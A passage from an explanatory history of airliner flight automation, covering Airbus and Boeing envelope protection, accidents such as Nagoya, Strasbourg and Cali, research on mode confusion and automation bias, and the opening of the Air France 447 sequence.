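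Two other control laws take over after failures. The table compares all three. Its figures come from SKYbrary and Evans, and its list of failures comes from FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, the documentation for a detailed flight-simulator model.

| | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick forward or back | Load factor | Load factor | Elevator angle |
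| Stick sideways | Rate of roll | Angle of the roll surfaces | Angle of the roll surfaces |
| Pitch limits | 30° up, 15° down | None | None |
| Bank limit | 67° | None | None |
| Load factor limit | 2.5 g | 2.5 g | None |
| Angle-of-attack limit | Just below the stall | None; a stall warning sounds | None; a stall warning sounds |
| When it applies | Normally, and after any single failure | After certain double or triple failures | Mainly after two or three inertial units fail |

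The inertial units measure the aircraft's attitude and acceleration, and without them the computers have too little information to enforce limits. Faults in two of the units that measure airspeed and altitude also remove normal law. If the computers lose all electrical power, the pilots can keep the aircraft roughly level with the rudder pedals and the trim wheel while they restart the system.

Stall protection disappears when several things have gone wrong, and the crew may never have needed to guard against a stall in that aircraft before. An Air France A330 was in alternate law, without this protection, when its crew stalled it over the Atlantic in 2009.

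### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with a control column and wheel, and Boeing wanted it to respond like an aircraft with mechanical controls. Its envelope protection makes the controls heavier and triggers warnings as the aircraft approaches a limit in bank, speed or angle of attack, but a pilot who pushes or pulls harder can exceed the limit. People in the industry therefore call Boeing's limits "soft" and Airbus's "hard". The protection is meant to tell the pilot that a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope, but, in words quoted by SKYbrary, "the ability to do so is not precluded". The 777 also has a guarded switch, absent from the A320, that disconnects the primary flight computers altogether.

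Airbus based its case on the causes of fatal accidents. John Lauber, who ran the company's safety office in Washington, told Evans that most involved either a loss of control or a crash into terrain by an aircraft under control, so Airbus had asked how fly-by-wire could help prevent both. It chose to let pilots use all the available performance without having to judge where the limit was. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick straight back to the stop, and the aircraft goes to its best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies takeoff thrust. Lauber maintained that the aircraft loses less height this way than when the pilot has to feel for the edge of the stall. Most airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers, and he saw no reason to let them fly in conditions they had not been trained for.

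Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who chaired a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, disagreed in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999). He accepted that protection systems had generally reduced accidents and did not object to limits as such, but he wanted pilots to have an override. A designer who denies them one, he argued, is assuming that the design has covered every contingency. His best example was a landing accident at Warsaw in September 1993, when an A320 aquaplaned on a wet runway. Software meant to stop pilots from deploying reverse thrust in flight required weight on both main wheels, and for some time there was not enough. The logic prevented the pilots from braking even though the aircraft was on the ground, and it overran the runway. Airbus later changed the logic so that weight on one wheel would partly extend the speed brakes.

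Rogers proposed a sidestick button to raise the load factor limit. One press would raise it from 2.5 to 3 g and a second press to 3.5 g, still within the structural reserve of about 3.8 g. Lauber replied that another half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into one, and that there were no data on which to base training for the button.

This dispute matters only at higher speeds, because the highest load factor a wing can produce is (V/Vs)², where V is the airspeed and Vs the stalling speed in level flight. An aircraft must fly at about 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 g, and at about 1.9 times to reach 3.5 g. Airliners on final approach fly at roughly 1.3 times the stalling speed, where the wing stalls at 1.7 g, so Rogers's button would have no effect there. It could matter in a dive, or in a fast descent towards a mountain.

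China Airlines 006, a 747 that rolled over and dived in 1985, could support either man's argument. Its crew pulled about 5 g on the way down, twice the A320's limit, and landed safely. For pilots like Rogers, this was a case where a hard limit might have killed everyone on board. Lauber answered that an Airbus A340 would not have got into the dive, because its autopilot would have stopped holding altitude when the speed fell too low and descended to regain speed. He was probably right about that flight, but his reply doesn't cover upsets with an outside cause, such as another aircraft's wake. Rogers also pointed out that Airbus itself had written a special control law for abnormal attitudes, so its engineers evidently thought the aircraft might end up in one.

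Boeing also sometimes limited the pilot's authority. Rogers noted that airlines could buy the 777 with a lower thrust rating than its engines could deliver, and that the software then prevented the crew from using the extra thrust, even in an emergency. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90, by contrast, let pilots get the extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a gate.

### Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 crashed at Nagoya in Japan after a very different conflict between pilots and a computer, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A300-600R, and the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya* stresses that this was not a fly-by-wire type. It did not stop the pilots from moving the elevator as they wished. They were fighting the autopilot, which they could have switched off with a button but left on too long.

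The sequence took 100 seconds, according to flight recorder timings in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission. The first officer was flying the approach by hand, with the autopilots off but the flight director and autothrottle on. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, a control next to the throttles that commands a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the go-around mode, which he failed to do, and to push the nose down and return to the glide path.

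Thirteen seconds after the go-around lever was triggered, someone engaged both autopilots. It is not clear from the voice recording who did it or why. Perhaps the crew hoped the autopilots would bring the aircraft back to the glide path, but with go-around mode still selected, they were set to climb. According to a letter from the NTSB, the horizontal stabilizer began to move about three seconds later.

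An airliner's tail controls pitch with the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the horizontal stabiliser, and with the stabiliser itself, which can tilt to trim the aircraft. To lower the nose, the first officer was pushing hard on the control column, which moved the elevator. Because the aircraft was not climbing, the autopilots tilted the stabiliser the other way, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its nose-up limit. The two deflections largely cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending more or less as the crew wanted while going far out of trim. The pilot could feel the resistance in the column but had no warning of what was causing it.

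The autopilots were off again after about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. At about 510 feet the captain took over. The aircraft was flying slowly at a high angle of attack, so alpha floor, which the A300 also had, increased the thrust. Because the engines hang below the wing, the extra thrust pushed the nose up, and so did the stabiliser. The captain decided to go around and added more thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, lost its speed, stalled and fell beside the runway.

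At Nagoya, a long, hard push on the wheel did not disengage the autopilot, whereas on Eastern 401 a nudge had apparently released altitude hold without the crew noticing. Airbus had warned in its manual that pushing against the autopilot would not cancel its trim commands, and had told crews to disconnect it. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the manual unclear and thought that neither pilot understood the override well enough.

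An Airbus service bulletin had already recommended, but not required, a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough on the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft. After the crash, regulators in France, the United States and Japan made the change compulsory, and China Airlines finished the work by September 1994.

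The US Federal Aviation Administration began a review of cockpit automation because of Nagoya. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), explains why an airline might postpone such a change. It observed that manufacturers often pay for compulsory changes, while airlines often pay for optional ones, which they seldom buy without a clear economic benefit unless an accident forces them to. The report did not apply this explanation to China Airlines in particular.

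### Who was in command

Rogers complained, in effect, that the pilot was still responsible for an aircraft the computer now controlled. Billings had tried to prevent this in 1991, and Rogers and Lauber, who was then at the NTSB, had reviewed drafts for him.

Billings began from the legal position of the pilot in command, which he summed up as ultimate responsibility with "essentially unlimited authority" to meet it. He therefore took it as an axiom that the human operator must be in command, and derived several requirements from it. To command effectively, pilots must be involved in the operation, which requires that they be informed about it. They must be able to monitor the automation, since it can fail in ways nobody predicted, and they can do this only if it normally behaves predictably. Because pilots also make mistakes, the automation should monitor them too. Pilots must know what the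 automation is set to do, and the automation must have information about what the pilots intend, because errors can't otherwise be distinguished from intended actions.

The A300's autopilot fell short of nearly all of these. It gave the crew no information about the stabiliser, and the effect of a push on the column depended on the mode. It also could not interpret a sustained push as a sign that the pilot wanted to land. The later modification dealt with this last problem crudely but sensibly, by treating force on the column as a sign of the pilot's intent. The 777's designers did much the same by making the autopilot disengage if a pilot overpowers it.

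The A320's limits are harder to judge by Billings's list. They are predictable, arguably more so than anything on the A300, because full back stick in normal law always means the same thing. But they restrict command, because a captain who decides the aircraft needs 3 g cannot get it and remains legally responsible for what happens next. Rogers's complaint is literally true here, though only in a part of the flight envelope that most pilots never enter. Everywhere else the A320 pilot chooses the path, the speed and whether to use the autopilot. Lauber compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which also override the driver's foot to stop the vehicle sooner, but Rogers answered that pilots can turn anti-skid off.

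Although Nagoya was the far worse accident, it fits the complaint less well. The pilots could disconnect the autopilots at any time, but they misunderstood what the autopilots were doing and left them on for about 30 seconds while the first officer pushed against them. By the time the autopilots were off, the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit. An extra button would not have helped, because the crew already had the override they needed and used it too late. Roughly half of the 12 factors the commission listed concerned the equipment, its manual or the missing modification. The captain's legal duty was the same as in 1964, but the investigators spread the blame much more widely.

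The FAA's team also found that many pilots wrongly believed an autopilot would never take an aircraft outside its normal envelope. On some types, the autopilot could slow the aircraft below its stall warning speed or take it above its maximum speed.

### The accident record

If hard limits often stopped pilots from saving their aircraft, it ought to show in the accident rates. The longest series comes from an interested party. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations, of which the third, from 1980, has screens and flight-management computers, and the fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire with envelope protection. These are its averages for the ten years to 2025:

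| Accidents per million flights | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0.00 |

According to Airbus, fourth-generation airliners have had a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than third-generation airliners since the A320's introduction. The fourth generation had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

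Airbus sells these aircraft and chose the categories. The fourth generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the figures cannot show that hard limits are better, even though Airbus types made 79% of the group's flights in 2025. The third generation includes the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, and its two crashes in which an automatic trim system called MCAS pushed the nose down. Airbus also left out the Air India 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would add less than 0.01 fatal accidents per million flights to the ten-year fourth-generation rate, which covers well over 100 million flights. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 2025, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight across a wider range of aircraft.

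Comparing both generations over the same decade removes the effect of general improvements in training and air traffic control, but not differences between the airlines that fly older and newer aircraft or the airports they use. Runway excursions, where an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Envelope protection does little to prevent excursions, yet the rate of fatal ones is also 60% lower in the fourth generation. Airbus credits newer technology for some of this, but its own overrun warning system is on only 18% of the world's fleet, so other differences between the two groups must account for part of the gap. Loss of control, which protection is meant to prevent, fell much further between the generations, and that is good evidence that protection works.

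Regulators and manufacturers appear to have accepted both hard and soft limits. *SE040* (2022), a safety recommendation for new designs reproduced on SKYbrary, calls for protection against low speed and excessive bank and allows for "hard or soft limits".

The best-known flight in which a hard limit took effect was US Airways 1549. On 15 January 2009 an A320 with 155 people on board hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched it in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Everyone survived, and the NTSB counted five serious injuries.

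Sullenberger chose the river and flew the approach, which no protection function could have done for him. The limits mattered in the last few seconds. He was flying slowly enough for the angle-of-attack protection to be active, and in the last 50 feet he pulled the stick fully back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The protection let him do this without any risk of stalling and dropping into the water, but the software also weakened his nose-up commands before the aircraft reached its maximum angle of attack. A passage from the NTSB's report, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, puts the angle at touchdown between 13 and 14 degrees, when the maximum was 17.5.

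A pilot with soft limits could have used those degrees and perhaps touched down more gently, or could have pulled slightly too far, and it is impossible to tell which from a single flight. Airbus's training had not told pilots that the protection could weaken their inputs in this way. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) recommended that airlines flying Airbus aircraft start teaching this, but did not recommend that Airbus remove the limit.

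## Mode confusion and the failure of monitoring, 1990 to 2007

Airbus had not told A320 pilots that the plane's protections could reduce the effect of pulling back on the stick just before touchdown. During the 1990s, pilots of every make of airliner ran into a more common version of this problem with the autopilot, the autothrottle and the FMS. Each of these systems follows different rules, called modes, at different times. Mode confusion is a pilot's mistaken belief about which mode is active or what it will do next.

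### How a mode changes

In a descent, the autopilot runs one mode for direction and another for height, while the autothrottle has its own mode for thrust or speed. Pilots change modes with buttons and knobs, but the autopilot can also change modes automatically when one is complete. For example, a pilot might set 5,000 feet in the altitude window and select a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. Near 5,000 feet, without further input from the pilot, the autopilot switches to a short "capture" mode that gradually levels the aircraft off, and then to altitude hold.

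The system may also change mode by itself when the aircraft strays outside the limits of the current mode. The FAA's 1996 report on cockpit automation gives an example from Boeing's vertical navigation mode, VNAV. If the airspeed drifts too far from the plan, the autopilot stops following the calculated descent path and controls the speed instead. The pilot's display changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD", and the aircraft will probably miss its next crossing altitude. In September 1994 a Tarom Airbus A310 near Paris-Orly exceeded the speed limit for its flap setting, and the resulting automatic mode change contributed to the stall that followed.

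Pilots are most likely to miss mode changes they did not directly command. The main notice of a change is usually a few letters on the primary flight display, which also shows attitude, speed and altitude. The letters may flash or have a box around them for a few seconds, but pilots are often looking elsewhere when the autopilot is on. On some aircraft types, the selector button lights up when a pilot presses it, whether or not the mode has engaged, so a pilot who checks the button can wrongly conclude that the mode is on.

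Pilots also had many modes to keep track of. The FAA's team listed five that a pilot could use for a descent. None of the airlines that commented used all five, but each mode was there because some customer wanted it. Pilots had learned a standard order for scanning the old dials, but there was no comparable routine for checking modes. Some airlines had their crews call out every mode change, while others thought the callouts would distract crews.

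### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 from Lyon hit a mountain during a night approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had planned to use the instrument landing system for the opposite end of the runway and then circle to land. When the controller warned of a delay, he accepted an approach that gave bearing and distance from a radio beacon but had no glide slope. The crew therefore had to set the descent themselves and check their height against their distance from the beacon.

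On the A320, a pilot used the same knob and small window to set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The captain had worked out during his briefing that the approach needed 3.3 degrees.

The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet a minute, so a 3.3-degree descent takes it down at about 820 feet per minute (14,200 × 0.058). This agrees with the 800 given in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. The Air Inter aircraft was still flying at about 170 knots over the ground, at which a 3.3-degree descent requires about 1,000 feet per minute. At that speed, 3,300 feet per minute is a descent of about 11 degrees, which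 is close to the angle at which the aircraft hit the mountain.

The flight recorder had not stored the mode, so investigators had to infer it. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) compares the recorded descent with simulations of both modes. In angle mode, even the steepest setting the window accepted, 9.9 degrees, gave only about 3,050 feet per minute. The recording showed the autopilot starting to ease the descent at about 2,250 feet per minute, as the simulation predicted for a vertical speed setting of 3,300. The commission concluded that the autopilot had almost certainly been in vertical speed mode.

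The commission could not establish why. The captain may have forgotten to change mode, or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display to metres. He may have meant to use vertical speed and set the figure from his briefing out of habit. The commission also did not rule out that the equipment had corrupted a correct selection, but thought this very improbable.

Whatever started the descent, the pilots had nearly a minute to notice it.

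| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 74 | The controller clears the aircraft for its final approach |
| 58 | The aircraft leaves level flight at 5,000 feet and the descent mode engages |
| 44 | The rate of descent passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| About 40 | The vertical speed needle reaches the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet per minute, and turns amber |
| 28 | The captain starts to extend the airbrakes because the speed is rising |
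| 18 | Nine nautical miles from the beacon, the aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum altitude, and neither pilot calls it out |
| 16 | The captain remarks that they need to watch the descent, while the co-pilot is talking about their alignment |
| 1 | A synthetic voice calls "two hundred" feet |

The aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet. On a normal descent it would have been at about 4,300 feet there, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an account by the RVS research group in Bielefeld.

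Both pilots were busy during that minute, and each was monitoring some part of the flight. The controller's instructions had brought the aircraft in to one side of the approach path, and the co-pilot twice told the captain, correctly, that he was turning too tightly. Within about 20 seconds of the final clearance, the crew also set the flaps, changed heading, started down and lowered the landing gear. When the captain saw the speed building up, he used the airbrakes but did not ask why an aircraft on a gentle descent should be accelerating. Seven weeks earlier he had shown that he could intervene, overriding the autopilot of another A320 when its descent reached 5,000 feet per minute.

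The cockpit displays gave him little help. The flight director bars were centred because the aircraft was doing what the autopilot had commanded. The window showed the selected number in figures about three times as large as the mode label, and the main screen did not repeat the number. Both pilots were also new to the A320. The captain had 162 hours on it and the co-pilot had 61.

The commission said it could not show that the layout had caused the accident, but it found that pilots often made this kind of error in A320 training. It also knew of two other flights on which trained pilots had made a similar mistake and a ground proximity warning had alerted them in time, which makes it hard to blame inexperience alone. During certification, observers recorded 81 crew errors on 50 test flights and traced none of them to confusion over modes, although the surviving records do not show for certain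 which modes the crews had used.

Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, mainly because early versions gave too many false alarms. The commission calculated that such a system would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact. Stopping the descent would have taken about 13 of those seconds, because pilots took five or six on average to react and the autopilot needed another seven. But the version available when Air Inter made its choice would also have given a false alarm earlier in this approach, and the commission thought a crew used to false alarms would very probably have ignored the real one.

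In February 1992 the French authorities warned airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an entry in its accident library, describes a later change to the window, which now shows vertical speed in full, as "-3300". This makes the error much easier to see, but only if the pilots look at the window.

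### Cali, 1995

The crew of American Airlines Flight 965 made their error in the FMS. On 20 December 1995, their Boeing 757 was descending along a mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia, on a clear, moonless night. The controller offered a straight-in approach to runway 19, and the crew accepted, which left them too high and short of time.

The controller had cleared the crew to Cali and asked them to report at Tulua, a beacon on the way. When they programmed a direct route to Cali, the FMS removed every point in between from the display, including Tulua. The crew then tried to enter Rozo, a beacon near the runway. Their chart identified it as R, so one of them typed "R". In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, another beacon on the same frequency. *Crash of a Boeing 757-223 near Buga*, from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, places Romeo 150 nautical miles from Rozo.

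A Boeing FMS draws a changed route on the map before the pilots accept it, so the map would have shown this one leading left, out of the valley. American's procedures required both pilots to agree before executing such a change, but one pilot executed it without the other's agreement, and the autopilot turned left towards Romeo. The crew took 87 seconds to select heading mode and start turning back. The aircraft was descending the whole time, and high ground now lay between it and the airport. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilots added power and pulled up, but they left the speed brakes extended. The 757 hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet. Four of the 163 people on board survived.

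Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, listed the crew's poor planning of the approach and "inadequate use of automation" first among the probable causes, followed by their failure to abandon the approach. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995*, the authority listed the deleted points and the mismatched names as contributing factors. Simmon (1998), in *Flight Safety Digest*, counted 27 errors by the crew, including entering the letter R.

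That ranking is fair to a point, because the crew could have climbed or asked to hold as soon as they were unsure of their position. But the design of the FMS made a small slip hard to notice and quick to take effect. The inertial system that Wiener and Curry described in 1980 had accepted a starting position in the wrong hemisphere, and 15 years later a more advanced computer accepted a beacon far off the route. Both entries were valid, and only a person who knew where the aircraft was supposed to go could have seen that they were wrong.

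### Where pilots look, and what they trust

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, did the best-known early research on mode awareness. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (1992), they collected reports from 135 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 and watched crews learning to fly it. The pilots described many occasions when the FMS had surprised them. In a second study, published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated trip with tasks chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. They managed routine work well and had difficulty mainly in unusual situations under time pressure, when some lost track of the active mode or could not predict what it would do. In a 1995 review, which the FAA cites, Sarter and Woods added that crews tend to discover an unwanted mode from the aircraft's behaviour, such as a strange speed, and seldom from the display that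 shows the mode.

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used an eye tracker to study how pilots monitored the mode labels, and reported the results in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). Twenty airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about an hour, in a scenario with several awkward automation events. They looked at speed, altitude and other basic readings far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected, or to notice one that had changed automatically. Sometimes a pilot looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the flight. This last failure comes from an incomplete understanding of the system, so brighter labels would not help with it.

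These studies used professional pilots but could not isolate the effect of the automation's reliability on attention. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh isolated it with students in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their 40 volunteers did simplified cockpit tasks on a computer. In the main experiment, they kept a marker on target by hand and managed a fuel system while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when the system missed a fault.

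Some volunteers worked with automation that caught a constant share of faults, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with constant automation noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with alternating automation noticed about 80%. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers noticed nearly all of the missed faults, whatever the automation's reliability.

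People can therefore monitor an automatic system well for a while if they have nothing else to do. Bainbridge worried about vigilance during long, empty watches, but these volunteers missed failures because other work competed for their attention, much as alignment with the runway did at Strasbourg. But the automation in the experiment failed several times in every session. A pilot may go years without seeing a serious autopilot failure, so a student's behaviour over two hours may not show how that pilot will behave.

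The word "complacency" is also open to challenge. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators sample instruments, pointed out that someone with several things to watch can look at each only some of the time. It is sensible to look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong, but even a person who does this perfectly will occasionally miss a failure. Calling an operator complacent would therefore require showing that he or she looked less often than the best strategy required. The Commission of Investigation reasoned similarly about Strasbourg. A pilot with no confidence in the automation would have to check it constantly, which is impossible, so confidence necessarily determines how long the pilot goes between checks. This reasoning is more convincing than a charge of laziness, and it explains why telling pilots to be vigilant has limited effect.

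Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied a related problem, automation bias, in which people rely on an automatic system's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction from the system. For *Automation Bias* (1998), they had 25 airline pilots each fly alone in a simulation where the automation loaded some changes wrongly, such as a new altitude or heading. Other displays showed the correct information, but the pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

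The simulation also included a false engine fire message while the other engine indications were normal. The pilots who received it shut the engine down, although they had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to justify doing so. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been present.

Mosier's study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the automation caused the omissions, since pilots also miss things without it. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made the comparison with 80 students in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

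In 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested professional crews and found that automation bias was about as strong in two-pilot crews as in pilots working alone. Neither special training nor display prompts to verify information made a measurable difference. The result is discouraging because checking each other's work is a large part of why airliners have two pilots.

### Accident counts, a new title and a lecture

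The NTSB's 1994 study, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990*, had already documented how often that check failed. It covers 37 accidents and 302 crew errors. In 31 of the accidents, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. Captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally, but the captain was flying in more than 80% of these accidents, so the person who needed to speak up was usually a junior crew member.

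The NTSB's review shows that weak monitoring was common in crew-related accidents well before most airlines had glass cockpits, but it cannot show that automation made monitoring worse. The figure of 31 out of 37 concerns how well pilots monitored each other, and many of the accidents happened on older aircraft with little automation. The NTSB also chose accidents in which the crew had made errors, and had no count of how often monitoring caught such errors on ordinary flights.

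The FAA's human factors team, which had members from the European authorities and advisers from three American universities, examined automation in its 1996 report. Because accidents were too rare to reveal much, the team also used incident reports, research and meetings with airlines, manufacturers and pilots. It heard concerns about mode awareness on every Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker type it examined. Pilots kept asking why the automation had done something and what it would do next. The team acknowledged that these aircraft had a better safety record than the previous generation, but saw a pattern of weaknesses that no single change would fix.

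The team found that some crews were now turning to the automation in unusual situations, where designers had assumed they would switch it off and fly by hand. In March 1995 the pilots of a Tarom A310 at Bucharest tried to engage the autopilot while the aircraft was rolling out of control with unequal thrust from its engines. The crew at Nagoya had engaged theirs when they had difficulty holding the glide slope. The team suggested that some pilots were losing confidence in their own flying compared with what they thought the automation could do.

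The team wanted airlines to explain when pilots should engage the autopilot, disconnect it or use a simpler mode. Before pilots used the FMS with passengers aboard, it wanted airlines to teach the system properly, especially the vertical modes, which some airlines barely covered. It also recommended extra guidance for crews on mode awareness until changes to design, training and operating procedures could deal with the problem more fully. It thought that calling out mode changes could be a way of working around a poor display. Airlines could change training soonest, since a redesigned cockpit would take years to reach the fleet.

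Regulators also renamed the monitoring pilot's role. Airlines had traditionally called the two roles "pilot flying" and "pilot not flying", and the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2000) still used those titles. It called for the pilot not flying to announce crossing altitudes on approaches without vertical guidance, a call that nobody had made nine miles from the Strasbourg beacon. The FAA's 2003 revision replaced "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring", reasoning that it made more sense to name pilots for what they were doing. The new title made monitoring a duty in its own right, but it did not specify where pilots should look or how often. Federal auditors were still questioning how well airlines taught monitoring in 2016.

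Pilots probably know Warren Vanderburgh's advice better than any of these documents. Vanderburgh, a captain and instructor at American Airlines, gave a lecture to the airline's pilots in 1997 that became known as "Children of the Magenta", after the colour of the programmed route on the map display. He described three levels of automation, which correspond to the three ways of flying a descent: by hand, with selections on the autopilot panel, or through the FMS. He complained that pilots stayed at the top level when it no longer suited the task. When their runway changed late or another aircraft was in their path, they looked down and typed into the FMS. He told them to drop a level whenever the automation confused them or added to their work, and if necessary to disconnect everything and fly by hand.

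Curry had recommended "turn it off" training in 1985, and Vanderburgh's version was easy to remember and apply. It would have suited Cali, where selecting a heading as soon as the aircraft turned the wrong way would have kept it closer to the valley. The crew did select a heading, but only after 87 seconds, and they kept descending. The advice would have been little use at Strasbourg, because the pilots showed no sign of confusion about the descent until the captain's remark 16 seconds before impact. Vanderburgh also assumed that a crew who switched everything off could fly the aircraft safely by hand.

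## Accidents that turned attention to manual flying, 2009 to 2013

By the summer of 2009, Vanderburgh's assumption looked doubtful. Between February and June, crews near Buffalo, near Amsterdam and over the Atlantic stalled three airliners that could still fly normally, and 287 people died. In 2013 a fourth crew let a Boeing 777 get too slow on an approach to San Francisco in good weather. After these accidents, regulators paid far more attention to how well airline pilots fly by hand, although hand flying was not the main problem in all of them.

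### Two stalls in February 2009

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier turboprop from Newark, was approaching Buffalo. According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the aircraft was at first too high and too fast, so the crew had to slow down. Trescott's *Flight 3407 Crash Info* uses the NTSB's animation to describe the last minute. The aircraft was level at 2,300 feet with its engines at idle, and it lost about 60 knots after the crew lowered the landing gear. The pilots did not add power, and the aircraft had no autothrottle to do it for them.

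The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, then went off. The correct response is to lower the nose and add power, but the captain pulled back. In an announcement reprinted in CAPA's *NTSB* (2010), the NTSB attributed the stall to the captain's response. The aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach, Colgan Air, Inc*.

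The Colgan crash is weak evidence about automation. The autopilot held altitude while the speed fell, as it had on China Airlines 006, but controlling the speed was the pilots' job throughout. Regional crews also make many more takeoffs and landings than long-haul crews, so they have more chances to practise. The accident matters here mainly because the victims' families lobbied Congress, which passed a law on pilot training and experience in 2010.

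Thirteen days after the Colgan crash, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot and autothrottle on. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter was showing a height of minus 8 feet. Using this reading, the autothrottle switched to "retard flare", the mode for the last moments before touchdown, and closed the throttles. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide slope, and the aircraft slowed.

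Controllers had brought the flight in high and close to the runway. A crew descending to the glide slope expects low thrust, so closed throttles would not have looked wrong at first. According to AeroSafety World's (2010) timeline, drawn from the Dutch investigation, the wrong mode became active about a minute and a half before the stick shaker. The speed fell below 144 knots at 750 feet, and the stick shaker went off 24 seconds later at 460 feet. Nine people died and 120 were injured.

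In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch board, Dekker (2009) classed the accident as an "automation surprise" and examined what pilots had been taught about the autothrottle in manuals and training. The board also faulted the crew for not abandoning the approach, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The 737's autopilot masked the problem for over a minute, much as Bainbridge had warned. The accident is good evidence about monitoring and the danger of relying on one sensor, but poor evidence about hand flying, because the autopilot was flying until the aircraft was about to stall.

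### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and disappeared over the Atlantic. Search teams recovered its flight recorders 23 months later. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

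At about 2:02 UTC, as the flight was entering a belt of tropical storms, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat was flying and was implicitly the captain's deputy, though he had fewer flying hours than his colleague (2,936 against 6,547). He was uneasy about the turbulence ahead and wanted to climb, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher.

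An A330 measures its airspeed using three pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Soon after 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked all three for a short time. When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law, in which they no longer prevent a stall. From then on the crew flew by hand, with the flight director appearing only intermittently on their displays.

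| Time (UTC) | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The right-seat pilot takes control, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up. The stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds, and starts reading out failure messages |
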